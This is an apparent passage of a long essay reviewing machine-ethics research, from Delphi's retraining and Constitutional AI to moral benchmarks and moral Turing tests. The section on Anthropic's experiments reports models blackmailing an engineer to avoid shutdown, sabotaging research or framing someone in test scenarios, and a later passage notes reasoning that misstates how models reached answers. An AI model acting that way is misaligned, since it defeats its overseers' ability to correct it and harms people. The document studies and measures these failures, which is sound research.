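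Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, about 105. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers reworded the statements with "should", as in "poor people *should* have the right to own property", the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

To reduce these errors, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into Delphi's public demo, about 59,000 of them concerning gender, race or another social identity. At least three annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on these answers and the original data.

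| Wording | Delphi's errors | Delphi+'s errors |
|---|---|---|
| "have the right to" | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| "should have the right to" | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Adding the word "should" removed more errors than the retraining did. Without it, a statement about people in North Korea can be read as a claim about what their government allows, and denying that claim may be accurate. Some of the 1.3% may therefore be misreadings of the question rather than prejudice. The errors that remained with the "should" wording are harder to explain this way.

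In Delphi+, people found the errors, decided what the right answers were, and retrained the model. The program only produced the answers that needed correcting. The researchers kept all 1.7 million original judgments and added new ones on topics that the original data had covered poorly. This can correct a prejudice if crowdworkers reject it when they see it stated plainly, but not if most of them would endorse it.

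### Checking a verdict against its parts

The other version, a hybrid, looks for contradictions among its own verdicts. It combines Delphi with ten moral principles based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the rules that thoughtful people already use, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". For "shooting a bear to save your child", the program works as follows:

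1. It splits the event into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and uses GPT-3 to write paraphrases of the whole.
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the event, the parts and the paraphrases. Another language model lists likely causes and effects, such as "kills a bear" and "to protect yourself". The program searches these for morally important terms and applies Gert's principles to what it finds.
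3. It marks every pair of verdicts that contradict each other.
4. It chooses which verdicts to keep, and returns the most common verdict among them.

The fourth step is a maximum satisfiability problem, which means satisfying as many conditions as possible when they can't all be satisfied. Each verdict that the program keeps earns points: 3 for Delphi's verdict on the event or a paraphrase, and 1 for its verdict on a part or a verdict from one of Gert's principles. Each contradictory pair earns 1 point unless the program keeps both verdicts. Dropping a verdict therefore raises the score only if it contradicts more of the remaining verdicts than it is worth in points. For Delphi's verdict on the whole event, that takes at least four contradictions.

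Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was neutral, but its verdicts on two paraphrases and on "mass genocide" alone were negative. Only "achieve a greater good" got a positive verdict. Three of the principles, each applied in two ways, added six negative verdicts, and the hybrid's final verdict was negative.

The hybrid thus detects errors without human help, but it corrects only its verdict on the current case. Delphi itself doesn't change and will return "neutral" the next time. People also supplied much of the standard. The researchers chose Gert's principles, while stressing that this was not an endorsement, and set the points by trying values on a development set, so the weights again came from comparison with human judgments.

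Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on morally charged queries that visitors had entered and that were difficult for Delphi. They counted the answer chosen by most of five annotators as correct. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on these queries but fell by 2.0% on ordinary items from Delphi's original data.

Both figures measure agreement with people's judgments. Removing contradictions increased that agreement on strange cases and reduced it on ordinary ones. The strange cases probably improved because Delphi's training data contained few phrases like "genocide for greater good", but its verdict on "genocide" was reliable. In ordinary cases, an action as a whole often deserves a different verdict from its parts, as when someone kills a bear to save a child. A program that treats such differences as contradictions will sometimes overrule a correct exception.

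If the two changes are in percentage points, the hybrid agrees with people more often overall only when at least 35% of the queries are of the difficult kind. A builder might still prefer it, because approving of genocide is a worse mistake than misjudging a phone call.

### Correcting people's judgments about kidneys

Unlike Delphi, which annotators corrected, the program Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want would help correct people. In their method for allocating kidneys, researchers first ask people which features of a patient should or should not influence the decision. They then clarify the answers, add features from moral theories in case respondents have forgotten any, and ask new respondents to check the result. In early surveys, the vast majority excluded race, gender, religion and wealth, and almost everyone included urgency and time on the waiting list.

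Respondents then choose between patients when some features favor one and some favor the other, because people are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each one matters. Machine learning produces a model of each person's choices, and researchers would adjust that model for three sources of error.

- **Bias:** The model leaves out features that people themselves consider irrelevant. Others can act as substitutes, as a postal code does for race, so the researchers would also compare the chances of a black patient and an otherwise similar white patient, and correct for any difference.
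- **Ignorance:** Participants get different amounts of information, and the researchers measure how their choices change. The model can then predict what less informed participants would have chosen if they had known more.
- **Confusion:** Participants see three, six or nine features of each patient. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the weight may be a result of confusion.

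The idea of correcting for ignorance comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirmation.

Here, experiments detect the errors by comparing judgments made in better and worse conditions. The correction changes the model's prediction, and the person decides whether to follow that prediction. A surgeon woken at night could compare her choice with the prediction of a model trained on hundreds of her own decisions. If her choice differed from the prediction, which is meant to reflect her own standard, she would have a reason to think again or consult the hospital's ethics committee.

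This is the only design so far that would reject some of the judgments it learned from and give a reason. But people have to accept that reason. If half the respondents think a criminal record should count and half call that a prejudice, the method can't determine whether to remove the record's influence. Confusion is also hard to distinguish from good judgment. A respondent may count a patient's five children in his favour, then reasonably give them less weight after learning that he was convicted of abusing them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge this difficulty, and hadn't run all of their proposed experiments.

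### A research programme for reflective equilibrium

*Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues including Sinnott-Armstrong and both Andersons, proposes a broader "computational reflective equilibrium" that a whole research community would carry out. Some researchers would express moral principles as logic, formulas or code, while others would measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public. They would then compare the principles with the intuitions on test cases and revise one or the other where they conflicted.

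Their example is again a program that allocates kidneys. Suppose it gives priority to patients in good general health, which seems reasonable. Researchers examine its decisions and find that poorer patients get fewer kidneys, because poverty has given them more illnesses. This conflicts with people's views about fairness. The researchers adjust the program, write down the principle they had left out, and test again.

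Awad and colleagues note that copying human judgments won't be enough when a new disease forces hospitals to ration beds and nobody has judged a similar case. They suggest that programs use the methods people use when no rule applies. One method is to ask how many people would want to do the same thing, estimate what would happen if they all did, and use the result to judge how acceptable the action is. Psychologists have turned this into an algorithm that predicts some human judgments.

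Unlike the formal models of reflective equilibrium, this proposal has no formula for deciding whether to give up the principle or the intuition. Awad and colleagues leave that decision to collective reflection, and consider who decides what is acceptable a key question. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) is more specific. In its design for software that supports negotiators, either the program or its user can object that an outcome looks unfair. They discuss what to change, but the user must approve any change and the system logs the reasons. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it also means the program can correct only what its user approves.

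### Training models on written principles

AI companies use correction on a much larger scale. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a constitution, a document that sets out principles for its behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that training begins with a model that people have already trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. This model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticises each answer using the constitution, and revises it. The company trains a model on the revised answers. That model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the less harmful of each pair according to a randomly chosen principle. The final stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for the kind of answer the judge prefers, using the judge's choices instead of human ratings of harmlessness.

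A model detects the errors, and training changes how later models answer. The company sets the standard by writing the principles. People no longer have to rate every answer for harmlessness, but a model's output now determines how a principle applies to a case.

The companies' published documents have become more than lists of rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which include goals, prohibitions, ways of resolving conflicts and character traits such as honesty. Anthropic's document discusses whether to rely on rules, which make behaviour predictable but can't anticipate every situation, or on judgment, which can adapt to new ones. According to its preface, the current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), has a crucial role in training.

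The clearest evidence about this kind of correction comes from Anthropic's experiments. In earlier tests, models placed in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of trials. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of additional training data to stop this.

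| Additional training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

To produce the advice, Claude invented a difficult situation for a user and drafted a response. It then reread the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section better. The last row shows the results without this rewriting. The comparison can't separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of a second attempt. But Claude had already been told to follow the constitution when it wrote the first drafts, so the instruction alone wasn't enough.

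Training on the advice data also worked in new kinds of cases. In the training examples a user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, but in the tests the AI itself is tempted to act. This training needed about a twenty-eighth as much text as training on scenarios resembling the tests. It also improved behaviour in a broader set of tests, where training on those scenarios did little. This is good evidence that explaining reasons helps a model in situations unlike its training examples.

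However, almost everyone agrees that blackmail and sabotage are wrong in these scenarios. The model had to apply an agreed standard under pressure, and the experiments don't show that it would find a defensible answer to a question people disagree about. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

### Following principles the model has not seen

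In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply whatever principles a user supplies, whereas Anthropic trains Claude on a particular constitution. Their models draft an answer, criticise the draft by the user's principles and then write a final version. The researchers trained them on random selections from 125 principles that people had proposed for AI systems and tested them on 16 others.

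They first trained each model to imitate critiques, most of which GPT-4.1 had written. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model if an AI judge found its final answer better than its draft. This reward alone would encourage the model to write bad drafts that are easy to improve, so its drafts also had to be at least as good as those of a frozen copy of the original model.

Across five models, another AI judge preferred the trained version to the original in 82.5–94.7% of comparisons when both received the new principles. The original did better when it was also told to criticise and revise its answers, but the trained version still won 66.8–86.9% of the time. Against a version of Constitutional AI, the method won about 77% of comparisons on the new principles.

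In the comparisons that people also judged, a majority preferred the trained model 85.3% of the time, against 91.3% for the AI judge, so the judge may be slightly too favourable. These principles are new only in a limited sense, because they come from the same collections as the training principles, which include "generate responses that are friendly". The researchers did find improvements with professional standards from medicine and finance, which the model had not trained on, although the improvements were smaller for some models. Bell and colleagues note that users have no explicit way to say which principle takes priority, so the model still has to resolve conflicts between principles.

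### Is this reflective equilibrium?

The philosopher Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that this kind of training resembles wide reflective equilibrium. In this comparison, the text a model first learns from corresponds to a person's unexamined intuitions, human ratings and selected examples to considered judgments, its learned behaviour to moral principles, and the constitution to a background theory. When testers provoke a bad answer, they have found a conflict that needs resolving.

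The fit is loose, since Brophy's scheme also includes the constitution as a set of moral principles. He points out a more important difference, which is that Constitutional AI keeps its principles fixed and changes only the model's answers. GenEth did the reverse and revised only its principles.

Brophy also points out that the designers do the real reflecting. They want a model to behave in an approved way, whereas a person seeking reflective equilibrium wants justified beliefs. The principles do change from time to time. Anthropic published a new constitution eight months after his paper and lists several Claude models among its authors. But these revisions happen outside the training process, and Anthropic decides what the final text contains.

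Brophy proposes that software measure how well a model's verdicts fit its principles, and that people reconsider the constitution when conflicts persist. This could reveal principles that are hard to apply together. It is less likely to reveal a principle that is clear but mistaken, because a model trained to follow that principle will tend to give verdicts that agree with it. For the same reason, a model's approval of the constitution it was trained on is weak evidence that the constitution is right.

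### Could a model drift without outside judgments?

A model that revises its answers until a critic approves them moves closer to the critic, but may not move closer to people. Suppose a critic matches people's judgments on 90 of 100 cases and a model matches them on 80. If the model revises every answer until the critic approves, it will match people on 90. Now suppose each revised model becomes the critic for the next one, and each new critic misapplies the principles in two more cases. After ten more rounds, the model matches people on only 70 cases, and nothing inside the process would reveal the decline because each critic has approved every answer.

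These numbers are invented, but experiments have found several of the conditions that would make drift possible. One is that critics can apply the wrong standard. *Reflect* (2026) describes a trial of Self-Refine, a method in which a model gives itself feedback and then revises. The researchers supplied a constitution, but the model sometimes based its feedback on principles it had probably absorbed in earlier training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. This made its answers fit the constitution less well, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions to refer to it more explicitly.

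Critics also interpret the same text differently. In *CAPE* (2025), different models agreed on only 67% of their critiques under Constitutional AI. Agreement was 99.7% when the researchers replaced the written principles with rules that a computer could execute. Such rules suit requirements that software can check exactly, unlike "treat people fairly." For moral principles, using a different model as the critic could therefore change many of the corrections even if the constitution stayed the same.

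A critic may also share the faults it is meant to find. In Anthropic's experiments, Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the model that scored Claude's answers in ordinary training. This worked even less well than the selection that left misbehaviour at 15%. They think the scoring model, like Claude, was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in such situations.

By contrast, Bell and colleagues found that a model can improve when it acts as its own judge. They trained Tulu-3-8B, a small open model, with different judges and compared the resulting models with the original.

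| Training | Wins against the original with the same principles | Wins against the original when also told to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, judged by the original model | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, judged by a stronger model | 94.7% | 86.9% |

Using the original model as judge gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the stronger judge did. This may be because models are better at recognising a good answer than at writing one straight away, as the researchers also suggest. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4's own rewritten advice was enough to remove nearly all of its misbehaviour in the tests.

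Both experiments still relied on some outside judgments. People wrote the principles, and Tulu had already learned from GPT-4.1's critiques. The judge in the second row was also a fixed copy, so it couldn't change along with the model it was judging. None of these studies followed a series of models in which each trained the next without new human judgments, so they don't show whether drift would occur or how fast.

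A builder could watch for drift by keeping some human judgments out of training and measuring how well each new version of the model agrees with them. Falling agreement would be a warning, but it could also mean that the model had corrected a mistake in those judgments.

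## How can a verdict be checked when there is no agreed right answer?

A builder can keep some human judgments out of training and measure how often a model agrees with them, but this doesn't show how often the model is right. Suppose people judge 100 cases and get 10 wrong. A model that copies them agrees with them on all 100 and is wrong about the same 10. A model that agrees with them on 90 might differ only where they are wrong, and so be right about all 100. Or it might repeat their 10 mistakes and add 10 of its own, and so be right about only 80. The builder can't tell these last two models apart without knowing which human judgments are wrong.

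If nobody has judged a case, the builder has no human judgment to score the model's verdict against. Asking people now may not help much, since their first answers to an unfamiliar question may change.

Agreement is still the usual test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Some papers count in several rows of this table:

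| What the papers measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference answer, for example from crowdworkers or experts | 52 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Whether verdicts fall within acceptable limits | 10 |
| Whether people can tell a model's answers from human ones, or prefer them | 7 |

### LaCroix's argument against moral benchmarks

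A benchmark is a set of test items and a measure of how well a model does on them. In image recognition, the items are photographs and the right answers are labels such as "apple". *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) cites an average label error rate of 3.3% in commonly used datasets, but anyone who doubts a label can check it against the photograph.

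LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers can't use moral dilemmas to check a machine's verdicts, because philosophers invented them for another purpose. A philosopher varies a case until people's intuitions change, then looks for the feature that made the difference. Foot, for example, was writing about abortion, and used a runaway tram because people have fewer fixed opinions about trams. If people have certain intuitions about two cases, this method can identify the feature that explains them, but it doesn't show that the intuitions are correct. LaCroix writes that moral dilemmas "have no right answer by design", so grading a machine on whether it finds the right answer is a category mistake.

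A benchmark made of dilemmas measures how closely a model agrees with survey respondents. LaCroix accepts that someone who denies that there are moral facts could call such agreement the best available target. He objects that researchers often present agreement as if it were ethics, and that this substitution becomes harder to notice as a benchmark becomes standard. He worries about what happens when companies can call a car "ethical" because it does well on trolley cases.

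LaCroix and Luccioni extend the argument to all moral benchmarks. A benchmark needs right answers, and philosophers disagree about whether morality has any. Moral realists think moral claims report facts. Error theorists think all such claims are false, and non-cognitivists think they express attitudes and so can't be true or false. Even if the realists are right, no test set can cover the endless rare situations in the world. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible. They would rather researchers discussed values and said whose values a system follows.

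This conclusion is too strong. A dispute about whether right answers exist doesn't show that there are none. A problem can also be hard by design and still have an answer, like a difficult math exam question. Thomson was sure in 1985 that the push was wrong, and rejected principles that allowed it. Rare situations are a problem for every test of a system that acts in the world, but a driving test is informative even though it can't cover every road. And many moral test items, such as whether genocide is acceptable for the greater good, aren't dilemmas, because almost everyone agrees on the answer.

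The argument does show that on disputed cases a benchmark score measures agreement with particular people, and that researchers should describe it that way. Snoswell and colleagues also think that most complex moral problems allow reasonable disagreement. They would test whether a model is reasonable, by which they mean that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. A tester can check for most of this without knowing the right answer to the disputed case.

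### Contradictions among a model's own answers

Consistency seems the easiest of these to test, because it only requires comparing a model's answers with each other. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested it in three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) using four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The others concern a library budget, a hospital that can fund only one of two programmes, and an employee who meets the criteria for dismissal but is sorry and in difficulty.

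For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions in terms of duty, three in terms of outcomes and three in terms of character. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical formulas. The researchers then compared every pair of answers within each set of three, for nine pairs in total. The table shows how many pairs conflicted.

| Wording of the questions | Dementia | Library | Hospital | Employee |
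|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outcomes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Character | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Nokhiz and colleagues emphasise that contradiction rates reached 78%, which was the rate for dementia and duty (seven of nine pairs). Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or 18%.

Even 18% may be too high. One duty question about the dementia scenario describes the lie as a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth, while another describes telling the truth as rigid adherence to a rule at a vulnerable person's expense. These questions concern opposite acts and supply opposite arguments, so a thoughtful person might also stress different points in answering them.

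Nokhiz and colleagues give two of Llama's answers as an example of a conflict. Both answers call the situation complex and say that the lie may be compassionate. One adds that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, while the other adds that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. The researchers count this as an inconsistency because the two conditions aren't equivalent. But the answers don't reach opposite verdicts, and someone could easily believe both.

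A cleaner test would change only a detail that shouldn't matter. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites such an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, who found that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This is better evidence of inconsistency because the emotional context gives no reason for a different verdict.

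### Answers that vary too little

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite fault. They gave 13 language models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat and a case of stolen food. Three AI judges classified the reasoning in more than 600 responses using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasoning at the lowest stages is about punishment and self-interest, in the middle stages about social expectations and rules, and at the highest stages about abstract principles.

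The judges put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, which Kasat and colleagues estimate are typical of only about 20% of people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Every model scored above 0.90 on a statistic that would equal 1 if the dilemma had no effect on the stage. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

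Kasat and colleagues argue that a system giving identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them. They suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them.

However, the outputs differed even though the stage, which describes the type of reason a model gives, stayed nearly constant. A human judge who always appeals to people's rights can still convict one defendant and acquit another. We may also learn little about language models in particular from the stage. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what companies train models to write, and that the AI judges have had similar training.

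The results comparing models' reasons with their choices are more relevant to testing a verdict. In most models, the stage of the reasoning broadly matched the stage of the chosen action. But some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for actions that fitted lower-stage reasoning better. This mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason at length. It would be a fault whatever the right verdict is, but it is hard to measure with Kohlberg's stages because people can choose the same action for very different reasons. For example, someone may refuse to steal food out of fear of prison or out of respect for property rights.

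### How much should the answers vary?

Nokhiz and colleagues treat variation in verdicts as a fault, while Kasat and colleagues treat a lack of variation as a fault. Either can be a fault, because a verdict should change when a sufficiently important moral detail changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail does.

A tester could write pairs of cases of both kinds and subtract one rate of change from the other. The figures below are invented.

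| Model | Verdict changes with a decisive detail | Verdict changes with an irrelevant detail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "wrong" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Usually attends to the right details | 90% | 10% | 80 |

A model that always answers "wrong" would seem perfectly consistent if the tester changed only irrelevant details. It scores zero when the tester measures how much more often the verdict changes with relevant details than with irrelevant ones.

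Somebody still has to decide which details matter, but people may agree about this even when they disagree about the verdict. Two doctors who would give a kidney to different patients can agree that the patients' names are irrelevant. In the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, the vast majority also said race and wealth shouldn't count, so a tester could vary those. The method doesn't help when the dispute is about relevance. If people disagree about the footbridge case because they disagree about whether physical force matters, a tester who labels force irrelevant is taking one side.

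A model can also pass this test with bad verdicts. One that always gives the kidney to the less ill patient would pass, because its answers change with the patients' health and not their names. To check whether a model weighs health sensibly, a tester has to look at its reasons.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades a model's reasoning against lists of points that experts think a good answer should include or avoid. In some of its 1,000 scenarios, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI agent must decide what to do, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

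The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. For each scenario, one of them wrote at least 20 criteria and another reviewed the list, which produced 23,018 criteria in total. They cover five things:

- identifying the relevant considerations
- reasoning in clear steps
- explaining how the considerations bear on each other
- giving practical help
- avoiding harmful or illegal advice

Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets. A response earns points for every positive criterion it meets and every negative one it avoids, equal to the criterion's weight without its sign. Its score is the percentage of possible points it earns. For example, if the weights are +3, +2, +1 and −3, a response that meets only the first and third criteria avoids the last, so it earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points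 out of 9, or 78%.

A list like this could favour one conclusion without its writer noticing. To check, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result suggests that a list can reward good reasoning on both sides of a dispute, which a benchmark that compares verdicts with an answer key cannot do.

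The researchers used the lists of criteria mainly to score the reasoning that models write before they answer, or a summary of it when the company doesn't release the original. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on explaining how considerations affect each other. Benchmark scores barely correlated with scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

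Some of the results may reflect how much a model writes. In several families of models, the smallest version scored highest, and the researchers suggest that large models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. When they adjusted the scores for length, the largest version came first in four of the five families. The lists also give a lot of credit for mentioning considerations. Identifying them accounts for 39% of the criteria, and explaining how they interact accounts for 24%.

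### When models write the lists

Zhu and Lazar suspected that the open answers understated what models know, because someone answering a question about a dilemma doesn't normally mention every consideration they know of. So they gave models the experts' task of writing a scoring list for each case. The same AI judge then checked how much of the experts' list appeared in the model's. The table shows the results for 100 cases, as percentages.

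| Model | Experts' points in the model's list | Score of the model's open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Every model did much better at writing lists. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can identify most of the considerations that experts do, and that earlier tests underestimated these models.

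But the lists barely separate strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.2 3B, which has only 3 billion parameters, comes within 3 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 8B beats Gemini. In the open answers, every large model leads every small one by nearly 10 points or more. Perhaps small models can identify almost as many considerations as large ones but are worse at using them. The measure may also be too easy, because general points such as "considers everyone affected" fit almost any dilemma. Scoring each case with a list written for a different case could test this. If the wrong list also captured, say, 70% of the experts' points, 81% would be unimpressive.

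In 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts'. The totals combine 11 models, so the same point may count several times. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The experts had slightly more extra points about consequences, harms and benefits than the models did, 917 to 878. Zhu and Lazar accept that philosophers may dispute whether advice about how to reason counts as a moral consideration.

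The instructions for MoReBench required experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 judged that many of the criteria were too specific and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The revision changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2.

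This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording, but not that the new wording is better. Some of the experts' criteria required an answer both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar object that each such criterion combines several demands. But explaining how a consideration affects the conclusion is harder than mentioning it, and may be what separates good moral reasoning from listing considerations. A builder can't use a test to decide which model to trust if nearly every model passes it, including a very small one.

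Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a scoring list can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it. They also point out that nobody has asked experts to write open answers under the same conditions as the models, so we can't tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person would get.

Both studies also make the task easier by describing each case in a short text, whose writer has already picked out most of the facts that matter. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. A hospital's file on a patient may contain hundreds of facts, and the important one may be missing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes noticing missing information among the five skills it tests. Only three of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether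 a model could recognise that it needed to know more.

### Imitation and understanding

A model could satisfy every criterion on a list by reproducing what people usually write about similar cases. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines performance as producing acceptable answers and competence as being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons.

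A model that has copied the usual verdict on the footbridge dilemma and a model that responds to the harm done to the man will both condemn pushing him. They may disagree about an unfamiliar case, where there is no agreed right answer to check them against.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two further difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. Moral verdicts depend on many considerations, including non-moral ones, so a tester can't tell from a good verdict which considerations produced it. A language model can also answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints, so the tester may not be measuring a stable position.

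Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, cases designed to expose a model that imitates familiar answers. Suppose the bystander on the footbridge can stop the trolley by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track. The description resembles the familiar case, but the push harms nobody, and almost everyone would approve. A model that labels the push wrong has probably copied the usual answer. Or suppose the five figures on the main track in the switch case are shop dummies. Throwing the switch would now kill a workman without saving anyone, and a model that still labels it right has made the same kind of mistake.

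These cases are useful because they have agreed answers, even though the dilemmas they resemble don't. The experiment that reversed a scenario's meaning by changing a word or two worked the same way. Kasat and colleagues suggest another version, in which the option that is easiest to defend in lofty language is the wrong one. A model that has learned only the language should tend to choose that option.

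Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a failure reveals a particular shortcut and a pass only rules out the shortcuts the tester thought of. Published cases also lose their value once they enter a model's training data. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 66 used fixed sets of cases, so newer models may have seen many of the questions before.

A tester can also check whether the reason a model gives affects its verdict. Suppose it awards the kidney to a patient "because she has three children". The tester removes the children and asks again. If the model still chooses her and now gives her age as the reason, the children probably weren't decisive. This isn't always a fault, since a person may have two reasons that are each sufficient. But if the verdict stays the same whichever reason the tester removes, the stated reasons explain very little. None of the papers that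 Snoswell and colleagues surveyed examined whether models actually based their verdicts on the justifications they gave. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even models trained to reason step by step often wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

None of these tests would show that a model cares about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A hospital doesn't have to settle whether a model cares, because it only needs to know whether the model's verdicts depend on the right facts.

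### Moral Turing tests

Another approach is to show people moral judgments or advice without saying whether a human or a machine wrote them. Researchers call this a moral Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether people can distinguish them from humans. People either guess which answer came from the machine or, in the comparative form of the test, say which answer is better.

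In a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues, described by Kasat and colleagues, people preferred models' moral judgments to human ones, and were only modestly better than chance at telling which were which. Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Snoswell and colleagues report several other studies in which models' answers were rated as equal to or better than people's, especially the answers of more recent models.

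These results show that people find the advice convincing, which matters if they are going to use it. But being hard to distinguish from a human is a poor goal for a model that is supposed to correct human errors. If people would wrongly let a patient's looks influence who gets a kidney, a model that ignored looks might be easier to distinguish from a human.

Readers can compare two pieces of advice without an agreed right answer, but their choices still depend on their own moral views. Suppose an ethicist and a model each advise on ten dilemmas, and the ethicist is right every time. The readers are mistaken about two of the dilemmas, and the model makes the same mistakes. If readers prefer the model's advice on those two and split evenly on the other eight, the model wins 2 + 4 = 6 of the ten comparisons. It beats the ethicist only because it shares the readers' mistakes.

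Readers may also reward qualities unrelated to being right, such as a warm tone or a confident style. And the advice can change the standard they judge it by. Nokhiz and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people ChatGPT's advice on dilemmas like the trolley problem. The advice was inconsistent, but it shifted people's moral judgments, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. If reading an answer makes people more likely to agree with it, their approval is partly an effect of the answer.

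A tester can reduce this effect by asking people for their own verdict and reasons before showing them the advice. If many then change their minds, the tester can ask which claim or argument persuaded them and check whether it is true or valid. An argument that passes this check is better evidence for the verdict than a high rating. People could still accept a bad argument that nobody in the group knows how to rebut.

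### What the tests could establish together

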